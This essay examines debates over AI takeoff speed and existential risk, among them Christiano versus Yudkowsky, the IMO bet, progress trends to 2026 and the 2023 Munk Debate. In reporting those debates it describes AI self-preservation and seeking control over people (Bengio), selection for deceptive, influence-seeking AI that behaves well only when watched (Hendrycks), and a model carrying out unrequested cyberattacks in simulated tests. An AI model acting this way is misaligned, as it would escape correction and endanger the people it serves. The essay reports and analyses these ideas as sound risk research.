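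### The cult comparison in 2026

People still use both sets of precedents. Aaronson notes, in a review of the same title, that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws on history from the Wright brothers to Chernobyl. In June 2026 Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* presented Cegłowski's 2016 talk to new readers, including Hawking's cat and Religion 2.0. It quotes his line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment" but omits the words that followed, "given our current technology". By 2026, researchers could experiment on AI systems that wrote software and held long conversations. That falls short of testing a superintelligence, but string theorists can do much less to test their ideas.

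The believers have also changed. Graves could already list prominent researchers who took the risk seriously, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, and by 2026 heads of leading AI laboratories were giving warnings themselves. In 2016, Cegłowski's favourite example of a man behaving like an imagined superintelligence was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and went on to lead OpenAI.

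Cegłowski's comparison to strangers from a remote compound doesn't fit people who run large companies very well, since his householder would probably let them in. Lanier's version fits them better, because he thought the myth of AI enriched whoever owned the biggest computers. By the test of odds, a listener learns little from a warning that makes a company's product sound powerful and attracts investors, because the company's head has a reason to give it whether or not it is true. She learns more from a warning that makes regulators more likely to restrict his company.

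## Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021, on long trends and single breakthroughs

In 2021, Yudkowsky returned to the subject of his 2008 debate with Hanson, this time arguing with Paul Christiano, who shared far more of his worries. Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, thought that advanced AI would be dangerous by default and that only deliberate effort would prevent a disaster. But he expected it to grow out of long, measurable trends, while Yudkowsky expected a breakthrough that hardly anyone would see coming. As in 2008, each side believed that the history of technology supported its view. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins its account of the dispute with the 2008 debate.

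### A test for slow takeoff

In a February 2018 essay, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

The world economy would have to grow by about 19 percent a year to double in four years (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19). Christiano put its recent growth at 3 to 4 percent, which doubles output in roughly twenty years, so even his "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. AI Impacts, a research project co-founded by Katja Grace, notes that Bostrom reserved "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and called one lasting months or years "moderate". AI Impacts also looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found none since about 3000 BC. Christiano said that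 a fast takeoff by his test would be something like the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times. He still gave it a probability of about 30 percent, and gave 10 to 20 percent to the wilder kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky imagined.

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, and a slightly worse superintelligence would still have enormous effects. Investors therefore have every reason to build the worse version as soon as they can. If somebody can raise a sum of money to build an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier for a weaker one that could transform it. Christiano thought this kind of reasoning had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

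The dispute matters for planning because Christiano's view implies that weaker AI will have transformed the world before people have to deal with the most dangerous systems. If he is wrong, the world may still look fairly normal when they do.

Yudkowsky thought economic output was the wrong measure. He expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until everybody suddenly died. He argued that modern economies block most improvements. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day but then have to wait for permission to sell it, and an AI that builds cheap houses is no use where building houses is illegal. Christiano replied that medicine and housing were poor examples, because explosive growth would start in factories, computer chips, solar panels, robots and mining equipment. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in several of the conversations, added that much of this work involves little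 contact with regulators or customers.

### Rival precedents

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in a chat channel in September 2021, and MIRI published the transcripts in November and December. Yudkowsky began by commenting on the 2018 essay almost line by line. He complained that it treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it, then explained away each exception. In his parody of the essay, "All the non-smooth outputs are not in the right reference class," but competitive manufacturing is. He asked what readers would think of an essay that treated fast takeoff as the default and objected to every argument for a slow one.

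A week later Christiano offered his own summary, which is about as clear a description of reference class tennis as either of them has given. By his account, he was saying that AI would be like early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels and genome sequencing, and Yudkowsky was saying that it would be like nuclear weapons. He added that Yudkowsky probably thought AI would be like all the historical technologies, that this implied a fast takeoff, and that only someone who picked a very odd thing to extrapolate could expect a slow one.

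| Precedent | Raised by | Lesson drawn | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and chimps | Yudkowsky | A small change in brains had huge effects. | Evolution wasn't trying to make chimps useful. |
| The atomic bomb | Yudkowsky | Reactors below the threshold produced very little power. | It is the extreme case, and it took years and tens of billions of dollars. |
| The Wright Flyer | Yudkowsky | Earlier prototypes did not fly 80 percent slower. | Aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered. |
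| Bitcoin | Yudkowsky | No earlier currency had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. | Bitcoin is small even beside the AI of 2021. |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Yudkowsky | It shocked its own field. | It was probably not worth much. |
| Computers, chips, solar panels | Christiano | Important technologies improve steadily. | Anyone can find some industries with smooth graphs. |
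| Translation and self-driving cars | Christiano | Progress is a long slog. | A car that copes with 99 percent of situations is almost worthless. |
| The growth of bird and primate brains | Christiano | The acceleration began long before humans. | Better brain design would produce the same pattern. |

Christiano admitted that he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for. Its lead developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. This suggests that he had guessed too low, though it doesn't show that AlphaFold 2 made much money.

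Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed more than the table shows. Christiano accepted that jumps happen, but thought they happen mostly in areas where few people work because little is at stake. In his view, as an invention becomes important, it draws money and researchers, and progress becomes predictable. He expected AI to attract trillions of dollars before it could end the world, leaving no easy discoveries for an outsider.

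Yudkowsky replied that money tends to concentrate in the wrong places. The Wrights accounted for a tiny part of all spending on travel, and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, came from a small team while other companies invested billions in "Better Software". So a trillion dollars could go into AI while someone developed the decisive prototype just outside the best-funded areas. He said Christiano's picture required a world with no secrets left, where every promising path already had several well-funded competitors.

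This is probably the most useful part of the exchange. It turns a dispute over which inventions resemble AI into a question about how many people will be working on the right approach, and with how much funding, shortly before it succeeds.

### Chimps, elephants and birds

Yudkowsky repeatedly cited the comparison between humans and chimps, which Christiano had called the best argument for a fast takeoff. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to chip handaxes and outwit one another. The same brains later let humans build nuclear power stations, which chimps cannot do even a tenth as well. Yudkowsky inferred that for some possible minds, a small change in design adds a huge range of abilities at once.

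Christiano had answered in 2018 that chimps are useless at science partly because evolution selected them for having offspring, not for doing science. AI developers, he argued, would reward even a feeble ability to do research, so it should appear early in a weak form and improve from there. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because the differences between evolution and engineering don't by themselves show that engineers will get smooth progress where evolution got a jump. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* critically examines Christiano's answer but shifts only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. It adds that even Christiano's version is much faster than any mainstream view, so settling the debate might change little in safety research.

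In 2021, Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimps mainly in having more neurons, along with other changes of a kind already under way in primates. Yudkowsky pointed out that an elephant's brain weighs three or four times as much as ours. He argued that if adding neurons were enough, elephants should have become intelligent long ago, and so should the large dinosaurs, since a bigger brain would have used a smaller share of their food. He concluded that hominids must have had better brain algorithms, which made extra neurons worth having.

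Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses. Christiano said that birds are clever with very small brains that use little energy, so evolution plainly doesn't produce everything that animals could sustain. He also thought that elephants might well have evolved human-level intelligence in another few tens of millions of years if primates hadn't done so first.

Christiano roughly calculated that extending the relationship between brain size and intelligence among living people down to a chimp-sized brain gives a score about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of about 40. He had expected chimps to be far less intelligent than this predicted, and when they seemed not to be, he took the theory of brain size more seriously. Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison was fair, since most people who score 40 have damaged brains rather than healthy small ones. The calculation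 also extrapolates far beyond the range of the human data it was based on.

They eventually realized that they had been discussing different transitions. Yudkowsky was explaining why hominids had outstripped elephants and dinosaurs, while Christiano and Cotra were asking what changed between chimps and humans. Yudkowsky still expected that many genes affecting the brain had changed in that later transition, but said that his theory did not require a major innovation there in the same way. This somewhat weakens his best precedent, which is striking because so little separates humans from chimps.

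### On either side of a threshold

Yudkowsky also had a mathematical reason to doubt that a slightly worse AI would have slightly smaller effects. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron produces on average *k* neutrons in the next generation, so after *n* generations one neutron has become *k*ⁿ. Yudkowsky compared *k* = 0.999 with *k* = 1.001. After 10,000 generations,

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005, while 1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000.

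A difference of 0.2 percent in *k* separates a reaction that dies out from one that explodes. If AI systems that improve AI systems work like this, a slightly worse AI will come before the dangerous one, but it may be only a month or an hour earlier. Yudkowsky noted that the first critical reactor also had an almost critical predecessor, which was the same pile an hour earlier.

Christiano preferred to ask how long an AI would take to improve itself explosively if people left it alone. He guessed that this time would roughly halve each year. A system that needs a month would then appear about five years before one that needs a day, since five halvings turn thirty days into about one. The slower system would therefore take off before the faster one existed. In the simplest version of his model, AI output doubles every year while humans do most of the research. Once AI takes over the research,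 the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and so on. These intervals add up to a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months), so Christiano's smooth curve also ends in an explosion.

Cotra asked when the time to takeoff, meaning explosive self-improvement, would stop being infinite. Everyone agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would never reach takeoff however long it ran. Yudkowsky expected the time to drop from infinite to quite short. Christiano expected it to drop to something very long and then shrink year by year, and he said this was probably their main disagreement. The histories of aeroplanes and solar panels offer little evidence on this question, because those technologies don't design their successors.

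### Counting the jumps

A list of examples can't show how common jumps are. Grace and her colleagues had tried to find out in a 2020 study of nearly forty technological trends, such as bridge span, ship size, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. They measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken to make the same progress at the earlier rate. If the record height for a building had been rising by two metres a year and a new tower beat it by 200 metres, that would be a jump of about a hundred years.

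They found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, along with about fifty smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb and a superconductor that works at unusually high temperatures. The researchers looked for jumps and followed up suggestions of where to find them, rather than choosing trends at random, so the study probably makes jumps look more common than they are.

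Someone on Christiano's side can point out that even a deliberate search found only ten jumps of a century or more, and that most of them did little to the economy at the time. Christiano told Yudkowsky that people had looked at every example they could find, and that almost none resembled what Yudkowsky expected of AI. Someone on Yudkowsky's side can answer that ten are enough to show that such jumps happen, and that one of them was a weapon that could destroy a city.

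Whether the bomb counts as a sudden jump also depends on the measure. It was worth thousands of years of earlier progress in explosives in energy per kilogram, but the evidence on energy per dollar is weak and shows no clear jump. Yudkowsky had anticipated this, asking sarcastically whether Christiano would like to dismiss the bomb as well, since somebody could surely draw a graph on which it looked like normal progress, perhaps one of destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry.

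### How far ahead was AlphaGo?

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned most often to the example of Go. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo had clearly broken the trend and caught people like Christiano unprepared. Christiano thought it was not much of a break and supported his view with a calculation.

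Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player puts on the board before the game. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and the best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs. DeepMind estimated that the AlphaGo of 2015 was four or five stones stronger. Christiano attributed one of those stones to running it on more hardware, so the remaining gain was about four stones in about four years, almost exactly on trend.

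But AlphaGo was a first version and was still improving quickly. Christiano estimated that its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, gained about eight more stones. That put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, and extra computing explained perhaps three of them. He first called this about six years ahead of schedule, then changed his estimate to five.

About two and a half hours later, he redid the calculation in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which meant sixteen years of progress in five years and put it eleven years ahead of the trend. Hardware accounted for at least two of those eleven years, and Elo ratings tend to overstate the gains of a program that plays against itself.

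| Measure | Period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap stones | 2012 to the first AlphaGo | About on trend |
| Handicap stones, less the effect of hardware | 2012 to AlphaGo Zero | 5 or 6 years ahead |
| Elo points | 2012 to AlphaGo Zero | 11 years ahead |
| Elo points, less hardware and self-play effects | 2012 to AlphaGo Zero | 7 to 9 years ahead |

His final overall guess was ten years, which he agreed was much more than five. He deserves credit for revising it in front of an opponent. Even so, a careful person using the same set of records had reached answers from zero to eleven years, mainly by changing when the period ended and what he counted.

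Yudkowsky suspected from the beginning that somebody had chosen to measure Go strength in stones because, in hindsight, that made progress look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. The graph was therefore not made in hindsight, but it doesn't show that anyone predicted AlphaGo's success. Yudkowsky did not remember anybody in the field saying, a year beforehand, that programs were about to beat the professionals, and he asked whether Christiano had said so at the time. Christiano offered to search his old comments. Yudkowsky had no forecast of his own to show either. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol, and he had not disagreed with them.

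Christiano also suggested measuring progress per dollar of research. Individual programmers had written most earlier Go programs, and then a large company put a whole team on the problem. He thought progress would look much smoother plotted against spending than against time, though he had not plotted it. If he is right, AlphaGo's jump came from heavy spending in a neglected field, and whether AI as a whole can jump in the same way depends on whether the decisive approach is still neglected when somebody finds it.

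### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano was irritated by the claim that reality kept surprising people who thought as he did. He said that if this were true, Yudkowsky should be able to beat him at forecasting, and he offered to bet on almost anything. He suggested test scores, the earnings of AI coding assistants, wages, robots and the size of industries, and invited Yudkowsky to name other quantities.

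Yudkowsky expected some trend to break sharply upwards, but he did not expect to be able to say which, and he would not name one. In 2015 he couldn't have told anyone that it would be Go. He was more interested in betting on a portfolio of trends. Cotra asked whether he would bet on six benchmarks, but they never agreed on terms. For any particular trend over the next few years, he and Christiano would have used the same standard methods and reached similar numbers.

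Christiano rightly concluded from this that if two ways of thinking give the same answers to every question anyone can check before the end, neither has the better record. Yudkowsky's theory could still be true, since a theory may make no distinctive predictions until near the end. But in that case he could not also claim that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had vindicated it.

Several attempts at a bet failed for other reasons:

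- Christiano predicted that Nvidia, which by his estimate sold its AI chips at ten times what they cost, would lose its lead and fall behind other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing view. (By *Fortune*'s account, Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026, to $96.2 billion a quarter. That doesn't measure the markup, but it hardly looks like a company in retreat.)
- Yudkowsky thought that language models would need a major change of design before they understood things deeply, whereas Christiano expected larger models and small improvements to be enough. When Christiano listed some possible changes and Yudkowsky sorted them into large and small, it emerged that by his standard large ones were already happening more than once a year.
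- Both agreed that if Tesla were preparing a factory that could build copies of itself, mines and chips included, they would be living in Christiano's world. They could find no equally clear sign of Yudkowsky's.

They made more progress when they discussed spending. Yudkowsky said that if spending on a single project to build human-level AI passed $50 billion, an observer should begin to suspect that Christiano was right. If it reached $10 trillion, he thought the evidence might favour Christiano by about twenty to one.

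### The Olympiad

In November 2021 they finally found a question on which they gave different numbers, which was how soon AI could succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a 4 percent chance that, in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to solve the hardest problem. That would normally be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra. For a gold medal he went up to 8 percent, according to the terms quoted on a prediction market page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would be capable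 of winning gold by the end of 2025 at more than 16 percent.

Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if he won. A bit is a factor of two in the odds, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally would then trust Yudkowsky two to one. The factor is two because Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a probability of 0.16 and Christiano had given it 0.08. Without a gold medal, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit.

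In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, one reader thought an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem, as Christiano had defined it, than to win gold. This was reasonable, because machines can routinely solve some problems that teenagers find very hard, and such a problem could appear in any of four contests. Christiano conceded that the reader might well be right.

In July 2024 DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, enough for a silver medal. They solved number 6, which only five human contestants had solved. But number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's definition the hardest problem was number 3, which DeepMind's systems had failed to solve. Without the exception for that combination of subjects, an event to which he had given 4 percent would have happened.

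Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that a year later, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, which had been given an 8 percent chance. Neither solved number 6, that year's hardest problem both by Christiano's rule and by common consent, so the event given a 4 percent chance did not happen.

According to a comment apparently by Christiano on another copy of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he would accept that he had lost if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had answered enough of the 2025 problems fully correctly to earn gold. The AI could write formal or ordinary proofs and generate many candidates, but it had to choose a single proof for the judges, and partial credit did not count. Five complete solutions are worth 35 points,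 exactly the threshold for gold, and Yudkowsky won by this rule.

Yudkowsky gained one bit of evidence over Christiano, on an event that both men had called unlikely. The contest was also a poor test of how far AI systems had advanced, because it had no problems of intermediate difficulty. Epoch AI argues that, by bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any AI had solved.

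The result was also not very relevant to whether progress comes in jumps. Christiano had written that success at the Olympiad might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40, so he regarded it mostly as evidence about when transformative AI would arrive. AI had won silver a year before gold, and at one point before the contest the prediction market stood at 69 percent. Progress was faster than Christiano had forecast, but it came in visible steps, as he had said it would.

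### The trends to 2026

Researchers have since built better measures of AI progress than either man had in 2021, including Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The best score has kept close to that pace, rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This looks a good deal like the gradual progress Christiano expected, with one acceleration and no sudden jump. Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that nobody predicted the acceleration. An average over many tests will also hide a leap in any one of them, much as he said world output would.

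METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019, though METR has since lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent. This fits Christiano's prediction of a steady curve that gradually steepens. But in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had by then reached, and a jump of the kind Yudkowsky feared would presumably occur in that range.

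The UK AI Security Institute's results on hacking fit Yudkowsky's view somewhat better. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the newest models performed above the earlier trend. Cotra had suggested in 2021 that upward breaks should count in Yudkowsky's favour even if he wouldn't bet on a particular one. According to *The Next Web*, the Institute reported in September that a version of GPT-6 Astra without its usual safeguards carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. Two models are too few to show whether this is a sudden jump or part of a steep trend, and the figure depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do.

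Spending on AI supports Christiano's view. He had said that low growth in AI would be evidence against him, and growth has not been low. *Tom's Hardware* counted about $725 billion of planned capital investment in 2026 by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. That total covers many data centres and uses, so it doesn't show that any single project has passed Yudkowsky's $50 billion.

Christiano's original test has no result yet, and the result may be misleading. If AI abilities rise smoothly and output first doubles within a single year in 2031, the takeoff would count as slow only if output had also doubled over the previous four years, growing by an average of 19 percent a year from the start of 2027. If companies took longer than that to put AI to use, the takeoff would count as fast even though AI abilities never jumped.

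## Public debates since 2023 on whether AI resembles a new species or an engineered machine

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in a chat channel where most people already took the danger of AI seriously. On 22 June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, four scientists had a similar argument in a concert hall in Toronto. The motion of this Munk Debate was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and the audience voted on it before and after the debate.

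Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on machine learning, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), Mitchell had already debated Russell in the same series on whether the quest for true AI was one of the great existential risks of our time.

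### What the four debaters compared AI to

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed each speaker shortly before the debate. LeCun told him that AI safety was "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one, and LeCun thought the same was true of human-level AI. He said engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in isolation where they could switch them off, and gradually make them smarter. If a safe version proved impossible, they would stop, as they had with the nuclear-powered cars that people seriously considered in the 1950s.

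Tegmark preferred to compare AI with a species. He said humans have usually driven other species extinct as a by-product of something else, such as cutting down a rainforest for money, and that an AI relentlessly pursuing a goal slightly different from ours could destroy us in the same way. He also feared that people would use AI to kill, and that humans would gradually lose control as companies, armies and governments handed decisions to AI because rivals who did so were winning.

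Bengio said that every earlier technology had been subservient to humanity because it could not think for itself. He also argued, as Russell had in 2014, that a capable AI would try to preserve itself to finish its task. He added that it would then have a reason to control its surroundings, including the people in them. When Griffiths suggested that intelligence had historically brought power, among species and among human societies, Bengio agreed and said he should have paid more attention to this earlier.

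Mitchell called AI systems tools with no desires or agency of their own. LeCun thought future systems might be far more capable than such tools, but he denied that they would want to rule. He said baboons and chimpanzees compete for dominance because they live in hierarchies, whereas orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone produces ambition, but not to Tegmark's rainforest example, in which the loggers had no wish to dominate the animals they wiped out.

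The speakers used more comparisons on stage, according to *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Video Highlight's summary of the recording. The main ones follow, with the other side's replies from the debate or the interviews.

| Comparison | Raised by | Point | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbojets | LeCun | Decades of hard engineering can make a dangerous machine reliable. | Gradual refinement works for weaker technologies, but superhuman AI is too powerful for it. |
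| Rocks, bombs, nuclear and biological weapons | Tegmark | The harm that technology can do keeps growing. | People with good intentions are more numerous and will have more powerful AI. |
| Extinct species | Tegmark | Conflicting goals can destroy the weaker side by accident. | Engineers choose an AI's goals and can make it docile. |
| Failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s | Mitchell | People have wrongly expected superintelligence before. | Most researchers also failed to foresee how soon AI would master language. |
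| Trains, jazz, writing and calculators | Opponents of the motion | People feared new things and then adapted. | Earlier machines replaced muscles, so people could still compete with their brains. |

The answer about muscles and brains is probably the best in the table, because it identifies a difference between AI and the earlier cases that would explain why people adapted to those and might not adapt to AI. The argument about the growing power of weapons persuaded some listeners less. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who reviewed the debate on the podcast MLST, complained that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism by which AI's "blast radius" would lead to human extinction.

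Mitchell also made an argument that did not depend on a precedent. She thought it a fallacy to imagine a machine that was smarter than people in every respect but lacked the common sense to see that nobody wants climate change solved by killing everyone. Byrnes (2023) replied in *Munk AI debate* that common sense includes both knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and caring about certain things, such as thinking it bad to murder a friend for his belongings. A highly capable sociopath fully understands the second part but is not moved by it, and Byrnes expected the same of AI unless researchers found a way to prevent it.

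### The vote

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Ninety-two percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the moderator asked for a show of hands and the organisers emailed ballots.

Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) initially reported a final vote of 61 to 39. A commenter on the post later gave the organisers' updated tally as 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a 3 percent swing and a win for the opponents.

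This is weak evidence that the opponents argued better. Nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many people returned the emailed ballot, or whether those who did were typical of the audience. Even with 500 replies from a random sample of the audience, chance would typically move the result by about two points. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that doesn't follow from the figures. The swing would have been the same if 20 percent had moved one way and 17 percent the other.

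It is also unclear what people were voting on. *Munk Debate on AI* notes that Tegmark said he was only arguing that the risk was not zero, while LeCun called it negligible. Von Wendt reports that LeCun compared it to the risk of being wiped out by an asteroid, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. Someone who believed AI had a one in a thousand chance of ending civilisation could reasonably have voted either way. Bengio's estimate of 10 to 50 percent also caused confusion. Von Wendt listed it as the chance of a catastrophe until a commenter, apparently Bengio himself, explained that it was the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

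Von Wendt, who admitted he was heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, had expected them to win easily. He guessed that their arguments were hard for newcomers to follow, whereas everyone already knows that people have always feared technology. He advised future speakers to explain why that precedent does not apply, instead of ignoring it.

### Gorillas and natural selection

Russell gave the species comparison its best-known form in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what humans decide. Russell's *gorilla problem* is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

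Russell used the gorillas only to raise the question. To explain how the danger would arise, he returned to his 2014 argument about machines with badly chosen goals. He now illustrated it with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Russell therefore proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, an option the gorillas' ancestors lacked because they did not design their successors.

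Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he knew of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. The exception he usually gives is a baby and its mother, and in 2025 he suggested that AI might need something like maternal instincts. A baby controls its mother through what she cares about, which suggests that control depends on motives at least as much as on intelligence, a point LeCun could agree with.

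Hinton also said that identical copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost at once, which no animal can do. People have to write books and give lectures. This makes AI unlike any known species, but the difference strengthens the worry.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the most detailed argument in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection operates, even without genes, wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and spread more or less widely because of those traits. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, since developers try many variants, base new models on old ones, and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour AI systems that need little human supervision, because anyone who insisted on keeping a person in charge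 would fall behind. In his view, it would often also favour systems that deceive people or acquire influence.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a share *p* of AI systems are of a pushier type and that in each generation people copy them 1 + *s* times as often as the rest. After *n* generations, the odds of meeting a pushy one are

(1 + *s*)ⁿ × *p* / (1 − *p*).

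If the pushy type starts at 1 percent and has a 10 percent advantage (*s* = 0.1), it becomes the majority after 49 generations, even if nobody wants that outcome. But if customers dislike pushy systems and copy them 10 percent less often, *s* is negative and the type disappears. The formula gives the speed of selection once *s* is known, and the dispute is about whether *s* is positive.

People have often succeeded in selecting for obedience. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev bred only the tamest foxes on a fur farm, and within a few decades most of their descendants sought out human company. Breeders have the advantage of being able to see the behaviour they want. If an AI behaved well only when watched, its developers would be selecting for good behaviour under observation, which is why Hendrycks's concern about deception matters so much to his case.

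AI systems also reproduce differently from a competing species. A program can copy itself far faster than any animal can reproduce, but it needs chips and electricity, and people to maintain both. For now AI is more like a crop than a rival species, because people decide how much of it to produce, as farmers do with wheat. That would change if AI systems came to run the power stations and chip factories, as Christiano expected when he discussed explosive growth.

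Whether AI systems have goals of their own is harder to settle. An AI agent with a task will choose intermediate steps that nobody specified, and Bengio's argument about self-preservation requires only this. Members of a species also keep their drives across situations throughout their lives, and researchers still disagree about whether trained models have anything comparable.

### Turbojets and toasters

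Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in the same month as the Munk Debate. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He argued that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He asked what hypothesis people worried about AI were testing and what would prove it false.

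Andreessen is right that AI did not inherit an animal's instincts, which is a reason not to expect it to be jealous or vengeful. But a machine can work against somebody without being alive or having feelings, as a chess program does when it takes its opponent's queen. To rule out the kind of accident that Tegmark and Bengio feared, Andreessen would have to show that people will always specify the right goal, or can always stop a machine that has the wrong one.

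LeCun's comparison is better because it includes a method. Early jets were dangerous and modern airliners are extremely safe, so people can make a dangerous machine reliable. How far this applies to AI depends on how people made jets safe.

Aviation regulators generally require that a failure that would destroy an airliner should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can establish this by flying. To be 95 percent confident that something fails less than once in *N* hours, an engineer needs about 3*N* hours without a failure. For one aircraft, three billion hours would take some 340,000 years. Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the parts. If an aircraft has two independent systems for the same job, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, then both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours:

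10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

This calculation requires parts that fail independently and at known rates. Neural networks currently meet neither condition. Developers know exactly what arithmetic a network performs, but they usually can't tell which of its billions of numbers would lead it to deceive someone, or how often it would. Copies of one model also share the same flaws, so a copy that checks another's work may miss its mistakes.

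AI is easier to test repeatedly than an aircraft. A developer can run a model millions of times, cheaply and without endangering passengers. However, the trials only cover situations that somebody thought to create, and a model, unlike a wing, may behave differently when it is being tested.

The development of the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, is an example of LeCun's method working. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of modifications without finding the cause, and flights resumed in March. In April another Comet broke up, killing 21. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside the fuselage thousands of times until it cracked from metal fatigue. This finding made later airliners safer.

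Aviation became safe partly because enough people survived its failures to investigate them. LeCun expected AI to become safe in the same way, with engineers finding the faults in mouse-level systems long before they built anything that could threaten humanity. Tegmark thought superhuman AI would be too powerful for this approach. They disagree about whether weak and strong systems have the same faults, and how quickly weak systems lead to strong ones. The history of aviation can't settle either question, because aircraft can't design their successors or hide their faults.

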